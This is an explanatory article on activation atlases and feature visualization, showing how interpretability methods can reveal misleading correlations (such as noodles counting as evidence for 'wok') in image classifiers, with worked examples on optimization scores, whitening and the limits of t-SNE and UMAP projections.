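# Activation atlases and feature visualization for finding misleading correlations in image classifiers

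## Image classifiers, activations and misleading correlations

An activation atlas is a map, made of small generated pictures, of what one layer of an image classifier responds to. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. One of its maps suggested that a well-known classifier counted noodles as evidence that a photograph showed a wok rather than a frying pan. Some background on the photographs, and on the arithmetic that turns them into labels, helps explain how noodles could count as evidence even though they are not part of a wok, and why the classifier's test score would not reveal this.

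### The photographs

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The standard list in this field comes from the part of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, that was used for a yearly competition starting in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the competition set has had the same 1,000 classes since 2012. It has 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, with another 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The classes include "frying pan", "snorkel", "carbonara" and 120 breeds of dog. Each photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows other things too.

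The organisers found candidate photographs by entering the name of each class and its synonyms into several image search engines, in English and a few other languages. Paid crowd workers then compared each candidate with a definition of the class and voted on whether it contained the object. The votes were very reliable. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found five wrong labels. But nobody recorded what else was in each picture, and the instructions encouraged workers to accept clutter and partly hidden objects for the sake of variety. In an average class, one instance of the object fills about 36 per cent of the photograph, which leaves room for things the label does not mention, such as the noodles in a photograph correctly labelled "wok".

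### From pixels to scores

The original atlases show the activations of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network's design and its win in the 2014 competition. The winning entry combined seven copies of the network, and its five best guesses missed the true label on 6.67 per cent of the test photographs.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers of arithmetic, each of which works on the output of the one before. The basic unit is the neuron, a small pattern detector with its own list of weights, which training sets. A neuron multiplies the numbers in a small patch of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and puts out the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

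activation = max(0, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + b)

Here the p's are the numbers in the patch, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. "Convolutional" means the network applies the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the image, so a detector for dogs' ears works as well in the top left corner as in the middle. Carter (2019), in a shorter Google announcement with the same title as the atlas article, gives a dog's ear as an example of what a neuron might respond to, and a high-contrast vertical line as a likely pattern for a neuron in an earlier layer.

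People who study the inside of InceptionV1 usually group its layers into blocks, named mixed3a through mixed5b, and call each block a layer. The output of mixed4c, about halfway through the network, is a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 neurons at each. The 512 numbers at one position form an **activation vector**, which lists how strongly each neuron in the layer responds at that position in a given image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the neuron, so an activation vector is a single column of the cube. One photograph gives 196 activation vectors at mixed4c. It gives only 49 at mixed5b, the last block, but each has 1,024 numbers and depends on a larger part of the photograph.

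Why work with whole columns, when single neurons would be simpler? Because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a neuron in mixed4e that responds to cats, to foxes and also to the bodies of cars. A high value for that neuron leaves open which of them is in the picture, and the other 831 values at the same position can help to settle it. (Usage varies here. *Feature Visualization* keeps the word "neuron" for a detector at one position and calls the same detector across all positions a "channel", while Carter and colleagues call the detector itself a neuron.)

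After mixed5b the network averages each neuron over the 49 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers for the whole photograph. A final layer then computes a separate weighted sum of those numbers for each of the 1,000 classes:

logit for "wok" = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄ + b

The **logit** is the score a classifier gives a class before it turns scores into probabilities. The network raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the 1,000 probabilities add up to one. The odds between two classes therefore depend only on the difference between their logits. If something in the picture raises the "wok" logit by 1 and doesn't change the "frying pan" logit, the odds of "wok" against "frying pan" go up by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The probability of "wok" can also rise without any new evidence for a wok, if the logits of other classes drop.

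Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues proposed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each square as a token, much as a language model treats a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Each token is a vector (768 numbers long in the base version), and in every layer self-attention mixes information between all the tokens, however far apart they are. So a transformer also has activation vectors at image positions, but the vector for one square may hold information from the other side of the image. In a convolutional network, information spreads only gradually between neighbouring patches.

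### Core features and misleading ones

A **misleading correlation**, which most of the literature calls a spurious correlation, is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training images but is not part of what the label means. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines the core features of a class as those that are "always a part of the object definition", and spurious features as those that are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it. Its example of a spurious feature is fingers, which appear in many photographs of band aids. For a wok, the deep curved bowl is a core feature and noodles are a spurious one.

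That definition depends on a judgement about meaning, which people can dispute. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal but arises from chance or from a third factor that affects both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few of the machine learning papers they reviewed used this causal definition. The others objected to a correlation for one of four reasons: it was irrelevant to the task, it would fail on new data, a human would not use it, or it could do harm. Whether the noodles count as spurious depends on which reason one uses. They are irrelevant to what a wok is, but a person looking at a blurry pan full of noodles might also say "wok", and might usually be right. Bell and Wang also point out that a correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful. For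 example, the range of the tides predicts how bright the night will be, because the phase of the moon affects both. Calling the noodles misleading therefore means only that they are not part of the meaning of "wok", and how much harm they do depends on where the classifier is used.

### Why training picks up the noodles

Suppose that a training set has 100 photographs of woks and 100 of frying pans, with noodles distributed like this (the numbers are invented):

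| | With noodles | Without noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Wok | 60 | 40 |
| Frying pan | 5 | 95 |

A rule that labels an image "wok" if it contains noodles and "frying pan" otherwise would get 60 woks and 95 frying pans right. That is 155 out of 200, or 77.5 per cent, compared with an average of 50 per cent for random guessing.

The shape of the pan is surely a better clue, but a classifier can learn to use both shape and noodles. Training adjusts all the weights together, in small steps, to reduce the average error over the training photographs, and using the noodles can reduce it further even when the classifier already relies mostly on shape. Suppose food covers most of the pan in a photograph, and the visible bit of rim favours "frying pan" by 4 to 1. Noodles are twelve times as common in the wok photographs as in the frying-pan ones. If the two clues are independent within each class, the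 combined odds are 12 to 4, or 3 to 1 for "wok". On photographs like these, "wok" is the right answer three times out of four, so a classifier that ignored the noodles would do worse.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) states formally that standard training minimises an average over all examples, and nothing in that average refers to the misleading feature. The noodles mislead the classifier on photographs of frying pans with noodles in them, but these make up 5 of the 200 photographs and so have little influence on the average. One can instead measure the error on the group the classifier does worst on, but this requires a record of which photographs contain noodles.

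A network can also rely on a misleading feature because it is easier to learn than the core feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give the example of a boat on blue water, where the blue background is simpler than the boat and gives training an easier way to reduce the error. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that when the misleading feature is common and strong, its contribution to the logit settles much sooner than the core feature's, and the network tends to ignore the core feature early in training.

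*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a controlled experiment that isolates the effect of how often a feature agrees with the label. The researchers made two copies of a set of images and gave each image an extra channel whose pixels were all on or all off. The channel agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, so it carried no information about the label in the combined set. They then made a second training set by repeating some of the images, so that agreement became more common than disagreement. The repetition added no new kind of picture, and the network could still learn from the original content, but the network trained on the second set relied more on the extra channel.

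### Why the test score does not show it

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on photographs not used in training. The ImageNet organisers collected their training, validation and test photographs with the same searches and voting, and divided them at random. This is good practice for most purposes, but it means that the correlation between noodles and woks also appears in the validation and test photographs. In the invented example, a fresh sample of 200 photographs would again have noodles in about 60 woks and 5 frying pans, and the noodle rule would again score about 77.5 per cent. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so at the same rate it would include two or three frying pans with noodles. If the classifier got them all wrong, this would look like ordinary error, and relying on noodles would still have raised its overall score.

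The same rule would do no better than a coin toss in a kitchen where cooks use frying pans for noodles as often as woks. If 60 of 100 woks and 60 of 100 frying pans contain noodles, the rule labels 60 woks and 40 frying pans correctly, which is half of the total.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. On new images with the same arrangement the network did very well. When the shapes moved to other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. Counting white pixels would have worked as well, since the moons were smaller. No test with the original arrangement can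 distinguish these rules from one that uses shape. (A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, since it applies the same detectors everywhere, but that does nothing about noodles.)

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a case with higher stakes. A classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because many of them come from real patterns in the world, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

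Looking at a classifier's mistakes may not help either. Singla and Feizi point out that a network could classify every image correctly using a misleading feature, leaving no mistakes to look at.

Networks more recent than the one from 2014 also have this problem. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) studied three vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. They removed one token at a time from ImageNet photographs and measured how far each network's confidence in the correct class fell. They then divided the largest fall from removing a token outside the annotators' box around the object by the largest fall from removing one inside it. Over the photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the network with ordinary supervised training and 0.35 for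 one trained with DINO, a method that does not use labels. For "ping-pong ball" it was above 3 in all three networks. This is partly because of the measure, since a ping-pong ball may fill a single token and some of the boxes are poor. But Kang and colleagues also found that the networks tended to focus on the person instead of the object in sports classes, and that the influential tokens in some photographs lay on a watermark.

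### What an inspector needs to know

If accuracy cannot answer the question, we have to look inside the network to find out which features it detects, such as noodles, and which of those features it uses for each class. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses feature visualization to show what the network detects and attribution to show how a detection affects the decision.

A classifier can detect noodles without relying on a misleading correlation. ImageNet has a class for carbonara, and a classifier that could not detect noodles would probably be bad at recognizing it. The problem arises when noodle activations also raise the logit for "wok" above the one for "frying pan". A complete list of the network's features would not reveal this, and neither would a list of the activations that matter for "wok" if nobody could tell which of them represented noodles. People can't tell this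 from the raw numbers, since an activation vector from mixed4c is 512 values without units.

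## Generating an image from an activation vector

Feature visualization makes such a vector readable by constructing an image that produces a similar response in the network. It searches for this image by starting with random noise and improving it in small steps. A search is necessary because each layer discards information and many different images give almost the same vector, so no formula can recover the pixels from the 512 numbers.

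### The optimization loop

Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Run the current image through the network, up to the layer of interest.
2. Compute a score for how well the response there fits the target.
3. Compute the gradient of the score, which says how much the score would change if each value in the image went up slightly.
4. Change all the values a little in the direction that raises the score, and start again.

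This is gradient ascent on the image, with the network's weights held fixed. Training uses the same calculation but changes the weights and keeps the images fixed.

For a neuron with two inputs and weights of 3 and −1, the gradient is (3, −1), as long as the neuron is active. With a step size of 0.1, the first input goes up by 0.3 and the second goes down by 0.1, which raises the activation by 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program must recompute it at every step. Most images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces an atlas on a smaller scale, uses 512 steps for each 80-pixel-wide picture.

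Researchers also look through the training photographs for the ones with the highest score, which is easier, but a photograph contains everything that happened to be in front of the camera. If the photographs that activate a neuron most all show noodles in a wok, the neuron might respond to the noodles or to the metal. Optimization starts from an image that contains neither, and the gradient changes it in whatever way raises the score. According to *Feature Visualization*, one reason to optimize is that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. This is a large advantage for finding misleading correlations, although some of the measures that make the images readable reduce it.

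### Noise, and how to suppress it

Without any constraint, the score climbs quickly, but the image fills with fine, high-contrast patterns that don't look like anything. These patterns are called "high-frequency" because the brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a classifier give the wrong label.

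Nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but layers that skip positions seem to be part of the cause. If a layer applies its neurons only at every second position, some pixels feed into more neurons than the pixels next to them, and the gradient is larger at those pixels. Each such layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, and gradient ascent copies it into the image.

One remedy is to penalize fine patterns directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) introduced a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and other researchers blurred the image after every step. Both also weaken the edges that real objects have. A bilateral filter, which blurs areas of similar colour but mostly leaves edges alone, works slightly better.

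Another method is to shift, scale and rotate the image at random before each step. If a fine checkerboard moves by one pixel, the light and dark squares swap places, so a pattern that produces the target activation only in one exact alignment fails on most steps. A dog's ear can still produce it after moving five pixels to the left. *Feature Visualization* uses settings that include shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5 per cent. The atlas notebook rotates images by up to 20 degrees and sometimes shrinks them to about two thirds of their size.

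The third remedy changes how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that change gradually to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The program can adjust these waves (the image's Fourier representation) instead of the pixels. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so the program scales them to make a step of a given size change a broad wave far more than a fine one. Because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, the program also replaces them with three mixtures that are uncorrelated in photographs.

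The Fourier representation can still produce any image, including one with fine patterns if the gradient keeps pushing the image toward them. It is therefore unclear whether the representation only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. *Feature Visualization* has evidence for each possibility. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving the image for as long as it runs, which suggests that it is just slow. But even when no other remedy is used, the Fourier version still seems to have fewer high-frequency patterns.

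The most realistic pictures come from a learned prior, which involves training a second network to generate photographs and searching only among the images it can produce. But it may then be impossible to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) raises this objection to earlier work on models that predict brain activity, because a face in the output may come from what the generator learned about faces. Similarly, if woks usually hold noodles in the generator's training photographs, the generator could add noodles to a picture of a wok even if the classifier ignored them.

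Much of the 2017 recipe is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that maximizing similarity to a direction in activation space often produced high-frequency artifacts, and applied the random transformations to remove them. *SALVE* (2025) combined random transformations with a total variation penalty and a penalty on large pixel values.

Bladon and Bent used the Fourier representation without a generator. When they optimized an image for a brain region that responds to faces, the result had recognizable facial features. The model predicted an activity of 0.343 for this image, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Fine coloured texture on top of the face contributed to the 0.343, but a greyscale version without that texture still reached 0.339. An optimized image can therefore be a much stronger stimulus than an ordinary example of the thing it resembles.

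### From one neuron to a whole activation vector

The loop works for any target whose score has a gradient. Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009, with a single unit as the target. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to convolutional image classifiers and generated images for whole classes.

To generate an image for a class, one can maximize either the class's logit or its probability, and maximizing the logit tends to give better images. The usual explanation is that the search can raise the probability by lowering the other logits, without adding anything that looks like the class. Another possible reason is that the conversion from logits to probabilities makes optimization harder.

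For a single neuron, the search usually returns one extreme example, which can suggest too narrow an interpretation. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in mixed4a whose image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then generated several images at once and added a term to the score that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs confirmed that fur texture was the common element, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

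A combination of neurons is a direction in activation space, the space that has one axis for each neuron. When the researchers added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable images too, though less often than single neurons did. But there are infinitely many directions, and the researchers wrote in *Feature Visualization* that they had "almost no clue" how to choose the meaningful ones.

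*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gets around this by using the combinations that actual photographs produce, their activation vectors. Feature visualization with a whole activation vector as its target is **feature inversion**. (Mahendran and Vedaldi had already reconstructed images from a network's internal representation in 2015.)

*Activation Grids*, a notebook that accompanies the 2018 article, collects the 196 activation vectors at mixed4d for a photograph of a dog and a cat. It generates an image from each vector and arranges the images in a grid, each at the position its vector came from. Grids from early layers show edges, and grids from later layers show more complex shapes and parts of objects.

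The simplest version of the grid is hard to read because an activation vector does not determine every detail of the picture. For example, some of the dog's snouts face left and others face right. A better version first uses non-negative matrix factorization to describe each vector as a mixture of six patterns, with no negative amounts. It then builds each picture from a part of its own and a part it shares with the pictures of similar vectors. This doesn't restrict what any picture can look like, but it makes similar vectors more likely to produce similar pictures. The grid becomes more pleasant to look at, but neighbouring snouts agree partly because of the shared parts, so their agreement is not evidence that the network represents which way a snout faces.

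The pictures also show little about how strong each response was. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore makes each picture's area proportional to the length of its activation vector. An atlas applies feature inversion to averages of many such vectors.

### The score used for atlases

Call the target vector v, and let h be the activation vector that the current image produces. The simplest score is the dot product h·v, which multiplies the two vectors neuron by neuron and adds up the results. It rises when h turns towards v, but it also rises when h just gets longer, and a long vector can win even if it points in a rather different direction. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses this score instead:

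score = (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| |v|)ⁿ

|h| and |v| are the lengths of h and v, and h·v divided by |h| |v| is the cosine of the angle between them. The score therefore equals the dot product times this cosine raised to the power n. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

Suppose a layer has just two neurons, one for noodles and one for fur, and the target is v = (1, 0), noodles without fur. One candidate image shows furry noodles and gives h = (10, 10). Another shows plain noodles and gives h = (6, 0). The first activation vector is 45 degrees from the target, so its cosine is about 0.71. The second points in the same direction as the target, so its cosine is 1.

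| Power n | Score for h = (10, 10) | Score for h = (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6 |

With the dot product alone (n = 0), the furry noodles score 10 and the plain noodles score 6. With n = 2, the plain noodles score 6 and the furry noodles 5. With n = 4, the power used in the atlas notebook, the plain noodles score much higher than the furry ones.

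The cosine alone would not work either, because an image with h = (0.01, 0) has an activation vector in exactly the right direction but hardly activates the network. *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) keeps the dot product in the score for this reason. It also uses n = 4, to search for images that activate two InceptionV1 neurons in any chosen proportion. For a pair of early neurons that respond to stripes in opposite orientations, the search mostly failed to activate both together, so a target vector can be one that no image comes close to producing.

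Feature inversion in this form reproduces the direction of the target v and ignores its length. Doubling v doubles every score and doesn't change the ranking of the images. If v = (1, 0), h = (12, 0) scores higher than h = (6, 0), even though it is further from v. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) chose to match the length too. They made atlases of a vision transformer for tissue images, using 8,192 steps per picture to minimize the squared distance between h and v. In the example above, that distance is 25 for h = (6, 0) and zero for h = (1, 0).

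The atlas method also uses **whitening**. Some neurons have much larger activations than others, and some tend to be active together, so the cloud of activation vectors is long in some directions and thin in others. Whitening rescales the space to even this out. The notebook does this by multiplying the target by the inverse of a matrix that records how strongly each pair of neurons is active together on average. For example, suppose two unrelated neurons have typical activations of 10 and 1, and the target is (10, 1). An image that matches the target exactly would get 100 points from the first neuron and 1 from the second, so the second would have little effect on the search. Whitening changes the target to (0.1, 1), so each neuron contributes 1 point.

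*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports only that whitening can improve the pictures and that the researchers did not yet fully understand why, so the explanation above is plausible but not established.

### Methods from 2023 to 2026

The 2017 recipe works on InceptionV1 but fails on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. The images had much more energy in the fine waves than real photographs do. They did not find this excess in images from older networks such as VGG. Adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

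MACO constrains the Fourier representation further. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their averages over real photographs and optimizes only the phases, so the fine waves cannot dominate the image. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so the search still has a good deal of freedom in what it depicts. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

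To measure the result, Fel and colleagues gave the generated class images to six other classifiers, which assigned between 48 and 97 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class, depending on the pair of networks. For images from the 2017 method the range was 20 to 64 per cent. They also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate a unit more. People who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen images from the 2017 method, who in turn did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images at all. (None of the three networks in that experiment was InceptionV1.)

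In one network, leaving out the cropping and noise raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues also warn that an image may have to depart from the statistics of natural photographs to reveal a misleading feature. If so, a method that requires natural statistics could hide some of the faults an inspector is looking for.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) optimize an image to match the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing an activation. They collect reference photographs, record how each neuron's activations are distributed over the positions in them, and optimize the image to have the same distribution. To compare two sets of activations, they sort both and take the differences rank by rank. Suppose an eye detector gives 9, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in a real photograph. A generated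 image that gives 0, 9, 0 and 1 matches perfectly, because the order of the positions doesn't matter. An image with eyes everywhere might give 9, 9, 8 and 7, which is a poor match, so the method discourages the repeated eyes and snouts that are common in older pictures.

They then tested whether CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, could recognize the class from the generated image. The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP's top prediction was correct, for two of the five networks they visualized. The row for real photographs gives CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet images that the visualized network had classified correctly.

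| Images | ResNet50 | ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| VITAL | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| MACO | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| 2017 Fourier method | 6.7 | 1.7 |

These are big differences, and 58 participants in a user study also found the VITAL images easier to interpret. But images score higher on the test when they resemble the class, and VITAL takes its statistics from photographs of the class. If most wok photographs contain noodles, a VITAL image of a wok may contain noodles even if the classifier doesn't use them.

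Görgün and colleagues address a version of this problem for neurons inside the network. A neuron that detects birds' beaks may have reference photographs full of grass, so they weight each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the neuron, which should remove the influence of the grass. With this weighting, they found that some of the neurons most relevant to "pineapple" detect collections of fruit, which appear in many of the pineapple training photographs.

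Other methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes such a model produce images with the desired effect on a classifier. Its images scored 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.82 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. This score mostly reflects the diffusion model and does not establish that the images accurately show what the classifier responds to.

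Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to text prompts because many features inside a network have no good description in words. They object to ordinary optimization for a different reason: it returns the single image with the highest score, and in a space with so many dimensions the extreme point can be quite unlike the typical images that activate a feature. They propose drawing samples from a distribution:

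q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is how common an image x is among natural images, s(x) is how strongly it activates the feature, and β sets the weight given to activation. With β = 1, if one image's activation is 2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other image is multiplied by about 7.4. This distribution is the closest to that of natural images among all distributions with the same average activation.

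Their sampler, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model to stand in for p and adjusts the image at each step along the gradient of s. They tested it on 100 features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder found in the vision model DINOv3. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. With the methods tuned to reach similar activations, four human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 for interpretability on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through prompts. The comparison did not include VITAL. EnergyDPS is slower than optimization and needs more memory.

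Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. The formula can also carry misleading correlations over from p to q, because two images that activate a feature equally have the same relative frequency in both. In the invented training set from earlier, 60 of the 100 woks contain noodles. If a feature responds only to the shape of the pan, about three in five of the samples that show woks would still contain noodles. To find out whether the feature depends on noodles, one would have to compare its activation on woks with and without them.

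## Building the atlas from a million activations

A grid of feature inversions covers only one photograph. To see what a layer responds to across all of ImageNet, one has to summarize the vectors from too many photographs to look at individually. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published an early attempt in 2014, arranging photographs on a plane so that those with similar activations were neighbours. This shows which photographs the network treats as similar, but not what in them makes them similar. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* keeps the arrangement but replaces the photographs with generated pictures.

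Carter and colleagues ran a million training photographs through InceptionV1 and kept one activation vector from each. They used a projection algorithm to place the vectors on a plane, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature inversion to turn each average into a picture. The computation takes between several minutes and several hours. Every step before the inversion discards information, and a rare feature such as noodles in a frying pan can get lost at any of them.

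### Which vectors go in

At mixed4c, the procedure samples one of each photograph's 196 positions at random, avoiding the edges, where the image border affects the activations. A million vectors come to about 1,000 per ImageNet class, though Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 in total were often enough.

They may be too few to reveal a misleading feature if it is rare. In the invented example from earlier, 60 per cent of woks and 5 per cent of frying pans contain noodles. If the noodles fill a quarter of each of those pictures, about 150 of the 1,000 wok vectors and 12 of the 1,000 frying-pan vectors come from noodles. With a tenth of the sample, there would be about 15 and 1. Noodles would still appear on the map, because carbonara and other dishes supply more noodle vectors, but a feature that occurs in only a few photographs of a single class could easily be missing.

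The choice of photographs also limits what an atlas can show, since it contains only the activations those photographs produce. Carter and colleagues used the training photographs because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognize. Training photographs suit a search for misleading correlations, which by definition hold in the training images, but they are less useful for predicting how a classifier will behave on unfamiliar images, such as X-rays from a new hospital. For that, one could collect the vectors from the new images. Carter and colleagues suggest a similar way to inspect an unknown dataset, using the atlas as a kind of histogram of the concepts in it.

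### From 512 numbers to two

The projection replaces each vector's 512 numbers with two coordinates. Carter and colleagues used two algorithms for this, t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018). Both are designed to keep each vector close to its nearest neighbours, and they lose most other information about distance.

t-SNE starts by converting distances into shares. For a given vector i, every other vector j gets a share of i's neighbourhood:

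share of j = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of the same expression over all vectors other than i)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two vectors in activation space. The algorithm sets the width σᵢ separately for each vector, so that every neighbourhood has about the same effective number of members. It then computes shares for the points on the plane, using 1/(1 + distance²) in place of the exponential, and moves the points until the two sets of shares match as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch penalises separating two close neighbours much more than placing two unrelated vectors side by side.

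UMAP begins with a graph that links each vector to its nearest neighbours. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by specialists including one of UMAP's creators, compares UMAP and t-SNE to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. According to the review, the main difference is that UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes its clusters tighter.

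The reviewers also tested six projection methods on four datasets. t-SNE kept the largest fraction of each point's ten nearest neighbours, but two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and multidimensional scaling, preserved distances better overall. In maps made with t-SNE or UMAP, the distance between two clusters doesn't indicate how far apart they were originally. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly consider the two methods suitable for finding neighbours and clusters but unsuitable for comparing distances or densities, or for judging how well classes are separated. They also reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis systems and found that 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of projection.

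If noodles and spaghetti squash are neighbours in an atlas, their activation vectors are probably similar, but we can infer little about how different two vectors are from seeing noodles and pans at opposite ends. An atlas can show a picture larger when more vectors fall in its cell, but size is a poor guide to how concentrated the vectors are in activation space, because the projection may have spread out a dense group or squeezed a loose one.

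Some distortion is unavoidable. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) gives lower bounds on the number of dimensions needed to preserve neighbourhoods faithfully, and two or three are too few for most data.

### Gaps and outliers

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that even a clear gap between clusters can mean very little. The formula for the shares shows why. If a vector has just two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 3, and 2σ² is 1, their weights are e⁻¹ and e⁻³, which gives the first neighbour 88 per cent of the neighbourhood and the second 12 per cent. Adding 100 to both squared distances shrinks both weights by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the shares don't change. But the distances change from 1 and 1.73 to 10.05 and 10.15, so the two neighbours are now almost equally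 far away.

t-SNE works only from the shares, so it can't tell these cases apart. Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that any well-clustered t-SNE map could also have come from data with clusters as weak as one likes. They built such an impostor for a real set of 2,638 biological cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original. With UMAP the clusters moved around, but the map looked much the same in character.

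This is a limited problem for an atlas, because an atlas relies mostly on neighbours, and the impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each vector has the same nearest neighbour. The proof also shows only that this can happen, not that it happens with InceptionV1's activations. But because it can happen, an empty strip between two regions of an atlas is not evidence that the network separates them sharply.

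Outliers are a bigger problem for anyone looking for rare features. The shares in every neighbourhood add up to 100 per cent, so even a vector far from everything has some neighbours with large shares, and t-SNE puts it near them. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large dataset, no t-SNE map can separate a point from the rest by a gap wider than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however extreme the point was in the original data. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. They also compared t-SNE with PCA on 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else.

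(Jeon and colleagues list finding outliers among the tasks that t-SNE and UMAP are good for, so specialists disagree about this. They judged suitability from earlier user studies and benchmarks, whereas Bergam and colleagues looked at extreme cases.)

A map can also hide the fact that a point is a mixture. De Bodt and colleagues note that in maps of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. Likewise, an activation vector from the spot where noodles meet the rim of a pan might end up among the noodles or among the rims.

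The atlas also depends on the projection's settings and starting positions. Carter and colleagues warn that it can be very sensitive to the settings, and that t-SNE and UMAP can give different results from the same vectors. It therefore seems sensible to make several atlases and give more weight to what appears in all of them.

### The average of a cell

On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a million vectors come to 100 per cell. Suppose a cell contains 100 vectors from shiny metal, all with a metal value of 10. Five of them also have a noodle value of 10, and for the other 95 it is 0. The average noodle value is then

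(5 × 10 + 95 × 0) / 100 = 0.5

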